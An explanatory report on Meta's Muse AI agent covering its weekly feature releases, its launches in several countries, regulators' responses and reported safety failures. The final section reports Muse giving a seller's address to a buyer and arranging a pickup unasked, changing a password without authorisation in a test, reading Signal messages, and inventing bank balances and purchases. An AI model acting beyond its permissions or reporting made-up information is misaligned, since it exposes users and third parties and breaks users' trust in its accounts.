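Meta launched Muse for Small Business on 29 September. Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026) describes it as an agent that works in the background towards a business's goals. Meta added spoken conversations to Muse on 5 November (Gangwar, *Meta's Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode*, 2026) and phone calls to businesses on 12 November (Bell, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*, 2026).

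### The counting rule

A week counts as having a new feature if, between Monday and Sunday, users became able to do something new with Muse. Announcements, new models, bug fixes and launches in new countries don't count. An existing ability on a new device doesn't count either, unless the device makes something new possible.

Leaving out announcements avoids counting the same feature in two different weeks. For example, Meta previewed spoken conversations at its Connect conference on 23 September and released them six weeks later, according to WebWire's *Give Your Muse a Voice*, a reprint of Meta's press release.

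Leaving out models is more debatable, since a better model can let Muse finish a task it used to fail. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), published on 12 October, calls the pair the company's most capable models to date. But Meta only promised to bring Muse Wonder to Muse "soon", so the release gave Muse's users nothing new to try that day.

The table dates a staged rollout from when the first ordinary users got the feature. Phone calls are the difficult case because Meta had been testing them with a limited group since September, as Keverenge reported in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (2026). The table lists them under November, when every paying subscriber in the US could use them.

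The launch week is the baseline. "None confirmed" leaves open whether Meta released something that week.

| Week (2026) | What shipped | For whom | Devices | Passes? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 Sept | Muse itself, with payments through Link | US adults | iPhone, Android, web, WhatsApp | Baseline | Meta |
| 14–20 Sept | None confirmed | – | – | Unknown | – |
| 21–27 Sept | Connect: preview of spoken conversations | – | – | Unknown; previews don't count | WebWire |
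| 28 Sept–4 Oct | Muse for Small Business | Small businesses | Unconfirmed | Probably | Meta |
| 5–11 Oct | None confirmed | – | – | Unknown | – |
| 12–18 Oct | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | – | – | Unknown; models don't count | Meta |
| 19–25 Oct | None confirmed | – | – | Unknown | – |
| 26 Oct–1 Nov | None confirmed | – | – | Unknown | – |
| 2–8 Nov | Spoken conversations and expressive avatars (staged) | US users | Muse app on mobile, web and Mac | Yes | Gangwar |
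| 9–15 Nov | Phone calls to US businesses (staged) | US subscribers, from $20 a month | Unconfirmed | Yes | Keverenge |
| 16–22 Nov | None confirmed | – | – | Unknown | – |
| 23–29 Nov | Launch in Britain | – | – | Unknown; new countries don't count | GeekRadar |
| 30 Nov–6 Dec | None confirmed | – | – | Unknown | – |

New features are confirmed in three of the 12 weeks, or 25%. Muse for Small Business is the weakest example of the three because it may mostly package existing abilities for a new group of customers. Without it, the confirmed share falls to two of 12 weeks, or about 17%.

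### What the gaps could hide

Both percentages are minimums, and the true shares could be as high as 100%, so the table neither confirms nor refutes the claim that Muse gained new features every week. If "every week" is meant literally, a single week shown to have had no new features would refute it.

A full set of release notes from Meta would be the best way to fill the gaps. App-store version histories would help less than for most apps, because Muse runs on Meta's servers and Meta can change what the agent can do without updating the app. An app update can also consist entirely of fixes.

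September is particularly hard to judge. Wang promoted connections to Shopify, PayPal, Expedia and Instacart that month, but the dates when users could first use them are unconfirmed. Muse could already use such sites through its browser, so a direct connection to Expedia or Instacart probably made tasks more reliable rather than newly possible. The PayPal connection is easier to count as a new feature if it gave people another way to pay. Together, the four connections probably amount to no more than one or two weeks' worth of features.

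Meta's launch post also said that Muse would "soon" support Shop Pay (Shopify's checkout service) and the password manager 1Password, and would come to Meta's AI glasses. Each of these would probably count as a new feature in the week it reached users, but their release dates are unconfirmed too.

Gangwar wrote on 6 November that Muse had received "a couple of upgrades" in its first two months, and gave the Muse Wonder models as the example. This was a passing remark rather than a count, but a reporter who covers the product would probably have noticed eight substantial features in eight weeks, so any additions in October were most likely small.

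Wang may have been promising weekly updates in the future, in which case most of the table is irrelevant. At most two full weeks passed between a remark in late November and 6 December. No new feature is confirmed for either week, but two weeks are far too few to judge a weekly schedule.

Different users also got different features. Someone who used Muse for free and didn't run a business gained one confirmed feature in 12 weeks, spoken conversations. This is probably the typical experience, since Meta expects most people to stay within the free tier.

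### What Meta showed at Connect

At Connect, Meta announced more plans than Muse features people could use that week. *Everything announced at Meta Connect 2026* (Holt, 2026) lists VR glasses and aviator-style Ray-Bans among the announcements. Zuckerberg also made a surprise announcement of a keychain gadget called the Muse Charm. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called most of what Meta showed "Science Projects" for early adopters.

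Some of the hardware was months away. The VR glasses are due in spring, according to Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026*. The report also covers new smart glasses without cameras, Meta's answer to worries about privacy. Techsponential expects the Muse Charm to reach the market before rival devices. The Charm would count as a new feature in the week buyers first received it, if it let them do something they couldn't do with Muse on a phone.

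Muse launched on iPhones, Android phones and the web. By 5 November, eight weeks later, it also had a Mac version with spoken conversations. Under the rule, the Mac release counts as a week's new feature only if it could do something the website couldn't, such as work with files on the computer.

### Voice and phone calls

Users talk to Muse by tapping a phone icon in the corner of the conversation screen. Muse answers aloud in one of hundreds of voices, and its avatar changes expression to match the conversation. Users can plan a trip or rehearse for an interview this way, according to WebWire's reprint. They can also give Muse a task while walking or when their hands are full, and it works in the background as they talk.

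Meta limited the feature to the US, but this excluded few people because Muse had not yet launched in Britain or the European Union. Blake noted in *Meta’s Muse Gets Real-Time Voice and Expressive Avatars, Not in Canada Yet* (2026) that Muse was still not on the App Store in Canada. Limiting the feature to the Muse app probably mattered more, since people who used their agent through WhatsApp had to switch apps to get it.

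Phone calls extend what Muse can accomplish much further. Muse can now schedule an appointment, reserve a table or wait on hold. Many small businesses take bookings only by phone, and for them neither a connected app nor a browser is any help. In the Lisbon example, Muse might fill in a big hotel's booking form but have no way to reach a guesthouse without a website. (It couldn't ring a guesthouse in Lisbon yet either, because the feature covers only businesses in the US.)

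Google offered a similar feature, Call for Me, on Pixel phones before Meta did, and extended it to the Pixel 10 in the same week. Keverenge reported that Grok Bot, another AI agent, can already call individuals who have consented, while Muse calls only businesses.

Owen (2026), in *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you*, cites a TechCrunch report that many businesses hang up on AI callers. Owen also notes that the report doesn't explain how calls count against a subscriber's weekly token allowance. Half an hour on hold might use very little of that allowance or a lot.

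Meta can't fix the hang-ups by itself. As with Amazon's block, the business has to cooperate, but here whoever answers the phone decides each time whether to do so. A feature can therefore ship on schedule, meet the counting rule and still fail often in practice.

The voice and phone releases came on consecutive Thursdays, which is the best evidence for weekly releases. This evidence holds only if the September trial of phone calls was a test. If its participants were ordinary users, phone calls were released in September, and only one week in November has a confirmed new feature.

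### How the team built Muse

Muse took about seven months to go from working prototype to launch, and the team spent most of that time making it reliable. Wang described the process in his October interview with David Senra, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *Alexandr Wang揭秘Muse诞生内幕* (2026).

The idea came from OpenClaw. Wang's colleague Nat Friedman told his OpenClaw agent that he wanted to drink more water, and it watched him through his cameras and praised him when he did. Friedman then gave Wang a prompt that made the agent question its user at length and write a psychological analysis. Wang's agent could also use his email and photos, and he compared the result to three years of therapy in one conversation.

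In February 2026 both men wrote memos for Meta's board. One of Friedman's was called "Trust Is a Must". The team built a prototype in one to two weeks and demonstrated it to the board. The prototype already had many elements of the final product, including the mascot and an early version of the Muse Charm.

But the prototype only occasionally did something delightful, and more often it broke. Wang thinks this unreliability is why enthusiasm for OpenClaw faded, because people had a few astonishing moments and then gave up on a product that usually disappointed them.

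The team responded with a spreadsheet of more than 100 specific behaviours and abilities that a good personal agent should have. For each one, they built a test, worked out how to train the model to do better, and set a minimum standard for launch and a higher one for good performance. At every review, they looked for the weakest areas and went back to work on them.

The team ran these tests on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. Many checkpoints met the minimum on about 80 rows and missed it on about 20, which the team decided wasn't good enough. The first to pass every row was a specially trained version of Muse Spark 1.3. Meta's announcement left open which version Muse launched on, and this result makes 1.3 much more likely.

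Eighty rows out of 100 would not be enough. If Muse succeeds at any given task 80% of the time and failures are independent, someone who tries ten tasks has only about an 11% chance of seeing no failures. That chance rises to about 60% at a 95% success rate and about 90% at 99%. Wang hasn't published the minimums, so it is impossible to tell which of these rates is closest to what a new user experiences.

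Tests of single abilities can also miss problems that appear when people use the whole product, so the team watched new users download Muse and start from scratch. It also ran A/B tests, which give different versions of the model to different users and compare the results. Wang said the experience was extremely sensitive to the model's quality, meaning whether it finished tasks consistently, explained itself clearly and came back to the user when it needed guidance.

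Shortly before launch, Meta opened Muse to a limited group of outsiders. Android Authority, citing the site Testing Catalog, reported that people would need an invite code or a place on a waitlist. The report called the test both an alpha and a beta, so it is unclear how finished Muse was by then.

Fewer than 200 people worked on the Muse model and product combined. Wang said that Meta's leaders knew Muse could be one of the company's most important products of the year, but kept other departments from joining the work. He wanted to avoid a product that combined the ideas of competing managers. According to DoNews, he named Friedman as the person whose thinking best represents the design.

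### Why the launch took until September

Wang attributes the seven months mainly to reliability, while others at Meta have stressed safety. DoNews reports that Muse was largely finished in May and that Zuckerberg insisted on waiting for better privacy and security. Vu Tran, a team member and former startup founder, wrote in September that he had wanted to release Muse ahead of competitors and improve it afterwards.

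"Largely finished" probably means that the app was nearly complete by May, and that the team then worked on the model and the safeguards at the same time. It can hardly mean that Muse met Wang's launch standard in May, because the first model to pass every row was a version of Muse Spark 1.3, and even version 1.1 didn't reach public preview until July.

The New York Times, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Zuckerberg pushed the launch through because he was worried by the sudden popularity in August of Instinct, which came from a company with 14 employees. According to the report, he called in Wang and Friedman to decide. Meta denies that competition brought the launch forward and points to the earlier delay.

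### Can Meta test features and still ship weekly?

Meta could release a new feature every week even if each took longer than a week to build, by working on several at once. It released spoken conversations 43 days after previewing them, and it tested phone calls for at least as long. If six weeks is typical, Meta would need about six features in progress at any time. That seems feasible for a team of nearly 200, although some of them also have to keep improving the model.

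The harder problem is that a new feature can make old ones worse. For example, training a model to be better on the phone could make it slightly worse at comparing flights, and the team would find out only by rerunning the other tests. Adding a connector is less risky because it can leave the model unchanged. It is unconfirmed whether Meta still holds every release to the full spreadsheet.

The counting rule is also a little unfair to Meta because it doesn't count work that makes existing abilities more dependable, which Wang described as the hardest part of building Muse. He told Senra that people start by giving an agent a very small task and hand over bigger ones only as it succeeds. A user whose table Muse has just booked incorrectly would benefit more from a week spent fixing that problem than from another feature.

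## Which countries has Muse reached, and what differs between them?

By 7 December 2026, Meta had launched Muse in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan, Singapore, Britain and the European Union. The agent is probably much the same everywhere, because it runs on Meta's servers. But the shops it connects to vary by country, and Meta released two of the newest features, spoken conversations and phone calls, only in the US. Britain's data protection regulator spoke to Meta before the launch there, but neither the regulator nor the European Commission is known to have approved Muse.

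### The first launches abroad

Canada was the first country Muse reached after the United States. Three days after the American launch, Wang said that Muse would arrive there "very soon" (Vegvari, *Meta Says Its New Muse AI Agent Is Coming to Canada*, 2026). A week later, on 18 September, Meta posted "Made it to Canada. Where to next?" on X and sent Canadians to its website to download Muse (Blake, *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*, 2026).

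Quintet (2026) reported in *Meta Launches Muse for Small Business in Canada* that the small-business version arrived in Canada on 29 September, the same day as in the US, with connections to Instagram, Facebook, Shopify and the accounting software QuickBooks.

Japan followed on 23 October. It was Muse's first launch in Asia, according to ケータイ Watch's *Meta、パーソナルAIエージェント「Muse」を日本で提供 目標設定でタスクを自律実行* (2026), and its first outside North America, according to Japan Today's *Meta launches personal AI agent Muse in Japan*. Five days later, people in Singapore could download the app from Apple's and Google's stores, as Koh reported in *Meta rolls out consumer AI agent in Singapore* (2026).

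Koh also dates the Canadian launch to 8 September, the same day as the American one. That is almost certainly a mistake, because on 11 September Wang was still promising a Canadian launch. Meta tends to report on the US and Canada as a single market, which may be how the two dates got merged.

Muse's launch in Mexico is harder to date. On 9 November Ingham listed Mexico with Singapore and Japan among the markets Muse had entered "over the past few weeks", but gave no date. The claim that Japan was the first market outside North America doesn't show whether Muse reached Mexico earlier, because Mexico is in North America. Koh's list of earlier launches omits Mexico, so the best guess is that Muse arrived there between 28 October and 9 November.

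Meta launched Muse in six more markets in the 90 days after the American launch, counting the European Union as one, or about one every 15 days. The launches were unevenly spaced, with five weeks between Canada and Japan, though Mexico may have come in between, and only 13 days between Britain and the EU.

### Britain

Meta launched Muse in Britain on Tuesday 24 November. Anyone aged 18 or over could use it on an iPhone, an Android phone, the muse.ai website or WhatsApp, according to *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK* (Faisal, 2026). Meta said Muse would come to its AI glasses in the coming months. It advertised the same kinds of tasks as in the American launch, such as booking travel, chasing a refund or building an itinerary.

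The British launch stands out for its local partners. Muse connected to eight retailers from the first day, according to AiSeek's *Meta brings Muse to the UK* (2026). Four sell mainly clothes: ASOS, Marks & Spencer, JD Sports and the Debenhams Group. The others include LookFantastic, which sells beauty products, and the supermarket Sainsbury's. Faisal also names the airline easyJet as a partner.

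These connections matter most for routine shopping. Muse can make a list and reorder goods through a connected shop, so a British user could ask it to repeat last week's Sainsbury's order and check the basket themselves before paying. If a supermarket is not connected to Muse, it would have to use its browser, which would probably be less reliable. AiSeek and Faisal do not name Amazon, which blocks Muse in the US, among the British partners.

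Meta's UK country director said the launch gave millions of people in Britain access to a personal agent. As AiSeek points out, this is not a count of users. It's also unclear how quickly people will start using the agent. Ingham cites a September survey of 1,000 small business owners in which 70% felt confident using generative AI but only 5% regularly used agentic tools. Small business owners are not typical consumers, but the gap suggests that being comfortable with a chatbot doesn't immediately lead people to use an agent.

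### The European Union

Muse launched in the EU on Monday 7 December. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) opens with examples of a ski weekend in the French Alps, clothes from a user's saved Reels in Milan and handmade gifts from Berlin's Christmas markets. In *Meta's Muse AI Agent Arrives on the App Store in the EU*, Levytam (2026) found the app listed in the same three countries, France, Italy and Germany. iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026) adds Romania.

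That makes four confirmed countries out of 27. Meta had published no list of countries or supported languages and no prices for the paid plans, according to SmartHome Kompass's *Meta Muse: KI-Agent startet in der EU* (2026), an article written with AI tools. Muse is probably available in all 27, since Meta announced an EU-wide launch, but someone in Estonia or Malta would have to check their app store to be sure.

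As in Britain, Muse is for adults only and works on iPhones, Android phones and the web, with AI glasses to follow. Availability on WhatsApp is less clear. Meta describes chatting with Muse there, but GeekRadar notes that the company lists only the phone apps and muse.ai as launch platforms, and iTouch.hu reports that Meta had not confirmed whether the WhatsApp version works across the whole EU.

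Meta also said that the launch combined global services with local partners, but did not name the partners. iTouch.hu lists Gmail, Google Calendar, Outlook and Spotify among the services that users can connect. Someone in Milan can therefore connect their email and calendar right away, but can't easily tell in advance whether Muse works with the shops they use. GeekRadar warns against guessing this from the British list.

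The EU launch was quick by Meta's standards. Meta's social network Threads reached the EU about five months after its American launch, and its chatbot, Meta AI, took about a year and a half. Muse took three months, although Meta asks Muse users for far more access to their private lives than it does with the other two products.

### How the markets compare

The table covers the four markets with the most detail. "Unconfirmed" means that Meta may offer something there, but no available account settles it.

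| | US | Britain | EU | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch (2026) | 8 Sept | 24 Nov | 7 Dec | 23 Oct |
| Minimum age | 18 | 18 | 18 | Unconfirmed |
| Devices | iPhone, Android, web, Mac | iPhone, Android, web | iPhone, Android, web | Phones; others unconfirmed |
| WhatsApp | Yes | Yes | Yes, but perhaps not everywhere | Unconfirmed |
| AI glasses | Promised | Promised | Promised | Unconfirmed |
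| Partners and connected services | Include Shopify, PayPal, Expedia, Instacart, Walmart and Best Buy | Include ASOS, M&S, JD Sports, Debenhams Group, LookFantastic, Sainsbury's and easyJet | Gmail, Outlook, Google Calendar, Spotify; local partners unnamed | Gmail, Google Calendar; two local services planned |
| Price | Free, or $20 or $100 a month | Free, with paid plans; prices unconfirmed | Free, with paid plans; no price list | Basic features free |
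| Training on conversations | On unless the user opts out | Probably the same | On unless the user opts out | Unconfirmed |
| Spoken conversations | Since 5 Nov | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Phone calls to businesses | Since 12 Nov, for subscribers | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Main source | Meta | Faisal | GeekRadar | Japan Today |

The clearest differences are in voice and phone calls. On 5 November, Meta released spoken conversations only to US users, although Muse was already available in Canada, Japan and Singapore. Japanese users could give Muse instructions by voice from the start, but this may just mean dictating a message, which is much simpler than a spoken conversation.

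Phone calls will probably be the slowest feature to spread. To call a restaurant in Naples, Muse has to speak good Italian to someone who may be busy and has never heard of it. Rules on automated calls and recording also vary by country. Until Meta extends the feature, a European on a paid plan may get more usage but not the phone calls that Americans get for $20 a month.

GeekRadar reports that the training setting is on by default in the EU too, although European data protection law is stricter than most American law. The help page it cites is Meta's British edition, so the same default probably applies in Britain.

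### What it takes to enter a country

Translating the app is a small part of expanding to a new country. An agent that shops and sends messages also needs local services to act through, and the laws on some of its actions differ between countries.

Meta doesn't require local partners before launching Muse in a country. In Japan, Muse could summarise unread Gmail messages and manage a calendar on the first day, but connections to Mercari, a marketplace for second-hand goods, and Money Forward ME, a personal finance app, were still to come. Masahiro Ajisawa, who runs Meta in Japan, said the company wanted to connect Muse to services people use regularly, according to RYT9's *เมตาเปิดตัว Muse เอเจนต์ AI ในญี่ปุ่น ตลาดแรกนอกอเมริกาเหนือ* (2026), which draws on the Kyodo news agency. In Britain, Meta had partners ready before the launch. Launching without them gets Muse into a country sooner,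 but makes the agent less useful when people first try it.

Meta's US launch post promised that Link, Stripe's wallet, would cover lost or damaged items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. It is unconfirmed whether the same cover applies in Britain and the EU.

The law partly makes up for this. Shoppers in Britain and the EU can usually cancel an online order within 14 days without giving a reason, so if Muse buys the wrong coat, the customer can normally send it back. But the right generally doesn't extend to flights or hotel rooms for particular dates. If Muse books a Londoner's trip to Lisbon for the wrong weekend, the customer would have to rely on the airline's and hotel's own terms, so the approval screen matters more for travel than for clothes.

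That screen also has to be in a language the user reads well, because Muse relies on people to spot a wrong date or recipient. The EU has 24 official languages. Wang's team held Muse to more than 100 standards before the American launch, and a model that meets them in English could easily fall short in Hungarian or Greek. Meta would have to repeat the tests in each language to find out, and whether it has done so is unconfirmed.

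Data protection law is harder to satisfy with an agent than with most apps, because an agent connected to a user's inbox has access to other people's information. If a friend writes to a Muse user about an illness, Muse may read the message, although the friend never signed up for Muse or saw its privacy notice. The user has some control over this through the choice of which apps to connect, but the friend has none.

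Financial rules can apply too. In the best-known success story from Wang's $1,000 challenge, an American's agent bought a new car insurance policy and cancelled the old one. In Britain, arranging insurance for customers is a regulated activity. An agent that only searches for prices may well fall outside those rules, but one that picks and buys a policy acts much more like an insurance broker.

### What British regulators said

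British regulators had been paying attention to agents for weeks before Muse arrived. The most important one for Muse is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. A new body, the Information Commission, formally took over the ICO's functions and powers on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), a government announcement. The regulator still published under the old initials in November.

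On 8 October Richard Nevinson of the ICO said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Stan reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026). In other words, a company is still responsible for the decisions its software makes. The ICO also opened a call for evidence that month on the data protection risks of agents.

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum then issued a joint statement on 30 October. Its members are the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator, Ofcom. Ingham reports that the regulators explained how existing law applies to personal agents and warned that these agents could "amplify and accelerate risks and introduce new ones". The regulators mentioned fraud, misleading recommendations and sharing personal information in ways users would not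 expect.

The CMA, which enforces consumer law, had also published research on agents and consumers. The forum then wrote to ministers about personal agents eight days before the British launch, according to *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026).

On 24 November the ICO, the CMA and the FCA each published a statement within hours of the launch. Faisal calls the statements coordinated warnings that privacy, consumer and financial rules all apply to agents. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), by its chief executive, Paul Arnold, is milder than that. It begins with the benefits agents could bring, such as saving people time, and then sets out what the ICO expects of Meta. It does not accuse the company of breaking any rule.

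Arnold wrote that before the launch, the ICO had been clear with Meta about its legal responsibilities, including the need to ensure that "users and the wider public" could understand and control how Muse uses their data. The "wider public" presumably includes people like the friend with the illness, who appear in somebody else's inbox. Meta will find that part of the requirement much harder to meet, because its controls are in an app those people don't have.

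Meta also agreed to a voluntary scheme in which the ICO will monitor Muse and receive reports from Meta. The ICO wants to examine the technology, the user experience and people's feedback as the product develops. Ongoing monitoring makes more sense than a single inspection for an agent that is supposed to gain features every week, because an inspection could be out of date within a month. The scheme depends on Meta's cooperation, though the ICO still has its legal powers if the scheme fails. It is unconfirmed how often Meta will report or whether the public will see the results.

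None of this means the ICO approved Muse, which would have required it to examine Muse and declare it lawful. The ICO told Meta what the law requires, and Meta launched on its own responsibility. Arnold's statement leaves it to Meta to ensure that its products "fully comply", so the ICO can still decide later that Muse does not.

On the day of the launch, the ICO also published guidance for people thinking of using an agent, according to KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch*. Such advice is useful, but it leaves some of the checking to the people who know least about how Muse works.

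### What EU authorities said

The European Commission has said much less. SmartHome Kompass reported that in late November the Commission confirmed Meta had announced the coming launch, but did not approve the launch. That shows even less involvement than the ICO had, since a company can announce a launch to a regulator without discussing the product with it. The Commission may have asked Meta questions in private, but this has not been confirmed.

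The EU's Digital Markets Act places extra duties on a few very large firms, known as gatekeepers, for services that the European Commission has designated as core platform services. These services include Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. iTouch.hu reports that Muse is not currently among them and that discussions about Meta's wider compliance in Europe are continuing.

Muse could join them one day, because the law covers virtual assistants. One of the usual tests is having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Muse had about 11 million accounts in the US and Canada after two months, so it is a long way from being designated on those grounds.

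The law could still affect Muse before then. A gatekeeper needs a user's consent to combine personal data from a designated service with data from its other products, even if those products aren't designated. At the American launch, Meta advertised that Muse could turn a recipe Reel saved on Instagram into a grocery list, which seems to combine data in this way. Someone who deliberately connects Instagram to Muse has arguably agreed to this, but it is harder to tell whether they understood how much of their Instagram history they were sharing.

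Ordinary data protection law also applies. Meta's lead regulator under that law is Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin. It is unconfirmed whether Meta consulted the commission about Muse, as it did the ICO.

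## How safe has Muse proved during its expansion?

Muse has read private messages that its users didn't know it could see, and it gave one man's home address to a stranger who wanted to buy something from him. It may also have shown people other users' bank balances, although Meta says the agent made up many of the messages in question. Nobody outside Meta can tell how common these failures are, because the company has not published the figures.

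### The bank balances

On 18 November, six days before Muse reached Britain, Reuters published *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), an investigation based on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. It describes staff complaining about things Muse had done without being asked. Many had written in a group where employees report problems to the team building the agent. The posts go back to the launch in September, but it is unconfirmed which failures staff had noticed by the end of the first week.

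One employee used Muse to get weather and tide information for his fishing. In November, Muse added "two bank updates" to its usual message, listing balances of $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it. "I'm afraid it's sending other's bank info to me," he wrote. Colleagues had received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't asked for and products they hadn't ordered.

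Muse was either mixing up accounts or hallucinating, which means presenting false information as true. Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations and that Meta had already dealt with them. He called the examples "isolated incidents". Reuters could not establish which explanation was right.

The exact dollars and cents are weak evidence of a leak, because a language model can invent a precise figure as easily as a round one. Meta isolates each user's virtual machine, which makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule it out. Users may still share the models and the systems that deliver messages, and a fault there could send one person's message to another. Hallucination probably explains most of the posts better, since it doesn't require the barriers between accounts to fail. But Roberts said "many" rather than "all", so some of the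 leaks could be real, and even one would be more serious than all the invented ones.

Meta could settle this by searching its records for whether another user's Muse looked up a Capital One balance of $2,722.58 shortly before the message went out. If one did, the employee was right to worry. It is unconfirmed whether Meta has done this search.

An invented balance can also do harm. The fisherman knew the figures weren't his, but someone who had connected a bank account might believe a false balance and overspend. Employees also reported that Muse made up information about purchases, which is a serious fault in an agent used most often for shopping.

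### How Muse read Signal messages

Another employee, who had Muse on her personal phone, got a reminder from it to answer a message her sister had sent on Signal, a messaging service popular with privacy-conscious people. "This seems like an extreme privacy violation," the employee wrote, adding that she had definitely not given Muse access to other apps. Her case became the best known of the group after Ma (2026) retold it for Fortune in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*.

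The evidence for this failure is much stronger than the evidence for the bank balances. Reuters reproduced the access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several operating systems, and it did so on an Android phone and an Apple laptop without using one of Meta's connectors. On Android it took the text from push notifications. On the Mac it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools, which help people with disabilities use their computers.

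Muse didn't break Signal's encryption. End-to-end encryption protects a message on its way from one device to another, but the receiving phone has to turn it back into ordinary text before anyone can read it. Any software that can see the screen or the notifications can then read it as well. (Signal lets people hide the text of messages in notifications, which should block the Android method but not the one on the Mac.)

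The testers had told Muse to read the messages, so their results confirm that it could access them, but not how often it does so unprompted. The evidence for that still comes from the employee's post and similar complaints from colleagues.

Roberts said Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. A colleague of the employee had found that Muse had permission to read notifications on Android by default. Both accounts can be true if people accept the permission during setup without realising how much it covers. A user might expect it to help Muse with a delivery update, for example, but it can also expose a sister's message or a login code from a bank. Meta could then truthfully say that the user had agreed, even though nobody had asked the user about Signal.

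Reuters's tests indicated that the problem was still there. A columnist for Inc. Magazine had also accused Muse of reading private chats in the Messages app on his Mac. The only confirmed response on the Mac came from Apple, which changed its operating system in the week of the Reuters story to give people more control over what agents do with their data. Whether the change stops the method the testers found is unconfirmed.

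### When Muse acted without asking

The most alarming public case involved Matt Robb, who had used Muse to handle his listing on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's classified ads service. According to screenshots he posted on Threads, Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup. Robb didn't realise that anyone was coming. In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) reported on 28 September that Meta was investigating, and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on an authorisation Robb had already given.

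If Muse exceeded its permissions, Sentinel failed to stop it, and Meta has a bug to fix. If Robb had authorised the sale in general terms, the system may have worked as designed. That would arguably be worse, because the same thing could happen to anyone who asks Muse to sell a sofa without considering that this means giving a stranger their address. Meta's findings are unconfirmed.

Meta knew before the launch that Muse could act without permission. In one test, it changed a user's password without being authorised to, according to 凤凰网's account of a New York Times report. (The summary above the article also says that Muse read private texts and disclosed an address in tests. Those details closely match complaints made after the launch, so the summary may have merged the two.)

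A different problem arose with phone calls, which Meta was testing with a limited group in September. Reuters reported that Meta tried sending some tasks to a "human concierge", a contractor who made the call (recounted in Pearl, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors*). One contractor reportedly behaved in a racist way. A person can probably handle a difficult call better than an early version of Muse, but a user who asks an agent to ring a clinic may not expect another person to learn why. It is unconfirmed what Meta told the people in the test, or whether contractors still make calls now that the feature is open to all US subscribers.

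### Montana's investigation

On Monday 23 November, Austin Knudsen, Montana's attorney general, announced that he was leading a group of states in a consumer protection and data privacy investigation into Meta over Muse. In his statement, he called the reports "troubling allegations that raise serious questions into Meta's handling of Montanans' private data", according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). Knudsen did not name the other states.

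Knudsen's office sent Meta a civil investigative demand, a formal request for documents, which attorneys general use before deciding whether to sue. It covers how Meta uses data from Muse's users, whether minors use the agent and how well its age checks work. Meta has 30 days to respond, until about 23 December. He wants to find out whether Meta broke Montana's consumer protection laws by failing to keep Muse safe and secure.

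Knudsen has not found that Meta did anything wrong. He was responding to published reports, so his announcement isn't independent evidence that Muse leaked anyone's bank balance. The announcement matters because, unlike journalists, he can demand internal documents.

96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* describes another possible explanation for the bank balances besides a mix-up of accounts, which is that sensitive details became visible to others through shared chat links. If so, the person who shared a conversation might have revealed more than they intended, and Meta would need to change how sharing works. That wouldn't explain why a balance turned up in a chat about tides, so there may be two separate problems.

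The demand also includes questions about any profile or page that Muse creates "for every person in the user's life". An agent has good reasons to keep such notes, since it will choose a better birthday present for the user's sister if it remembers that she has given up alcohol. But the sister has no say in whether Muse keeps notes on her, and neither does anyone who writes to a connected inbox. Seven weeks before Knudsen's announcement, Krištopaitytė (2026) warned in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that the 3.9 billion people who use Meta's products could end up in Muse's memory this way. That figure is an upper limit, and the number of people Muse has taken notes on is unconfirmed.

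Knudsen had already won a multimillion-dollar settlement for Montana earlier in 2026 over claims that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to minors. This may be why he asks about children in his demand, although Muse is for adults only.

Meta did not slow its expansion while these questions were open. It launched Muse in Britain the day after Knudsen's announcement and in the European Union 13 days after that, when it still had about half its time to respond. Nobody has tied any of the known failures to a launch in a new country, but Meta was adding users before it had publicly explained the problems reported by existing users.

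### Which failures could an approval step catch?

An approval step works only if Muse pauses before acting and the person it asks can see what would go wrong. Some of the known failures meet both conditions.

| Failure | Kind | Evidence | Meta's response | Could approval catch it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a password in a test | Acting without approval | Unnamed people who spoke to The New York Times | Unconfirmed | Yes | 凤凰网 |
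| Gave out a seller's address | Acting without approval, or misreading an instruction | Seller's screenshots | Was investigating in September | Yes, if the request mentioned the address and the visit | Sood |
| Read Signal messages | Acting without specific approval | Employee's post and Reuters' tests | Users grant the permissions | Yes, if Muse asked before first reading them | Paul |
| Passed calls to contractors | Sharing data in an unexpected way | Reuters report | Unconfirmed | Yes, if users knew a person would call | Pearl |
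| Sent unfamiliar bank balances | Leak between accounts, or hallucination | Employee's post | "Many" such messages were hallucinations | No | Paul |
| Made up purchases | Hallucination | Employees' posts | "Isolated incidents" | No | Paul |

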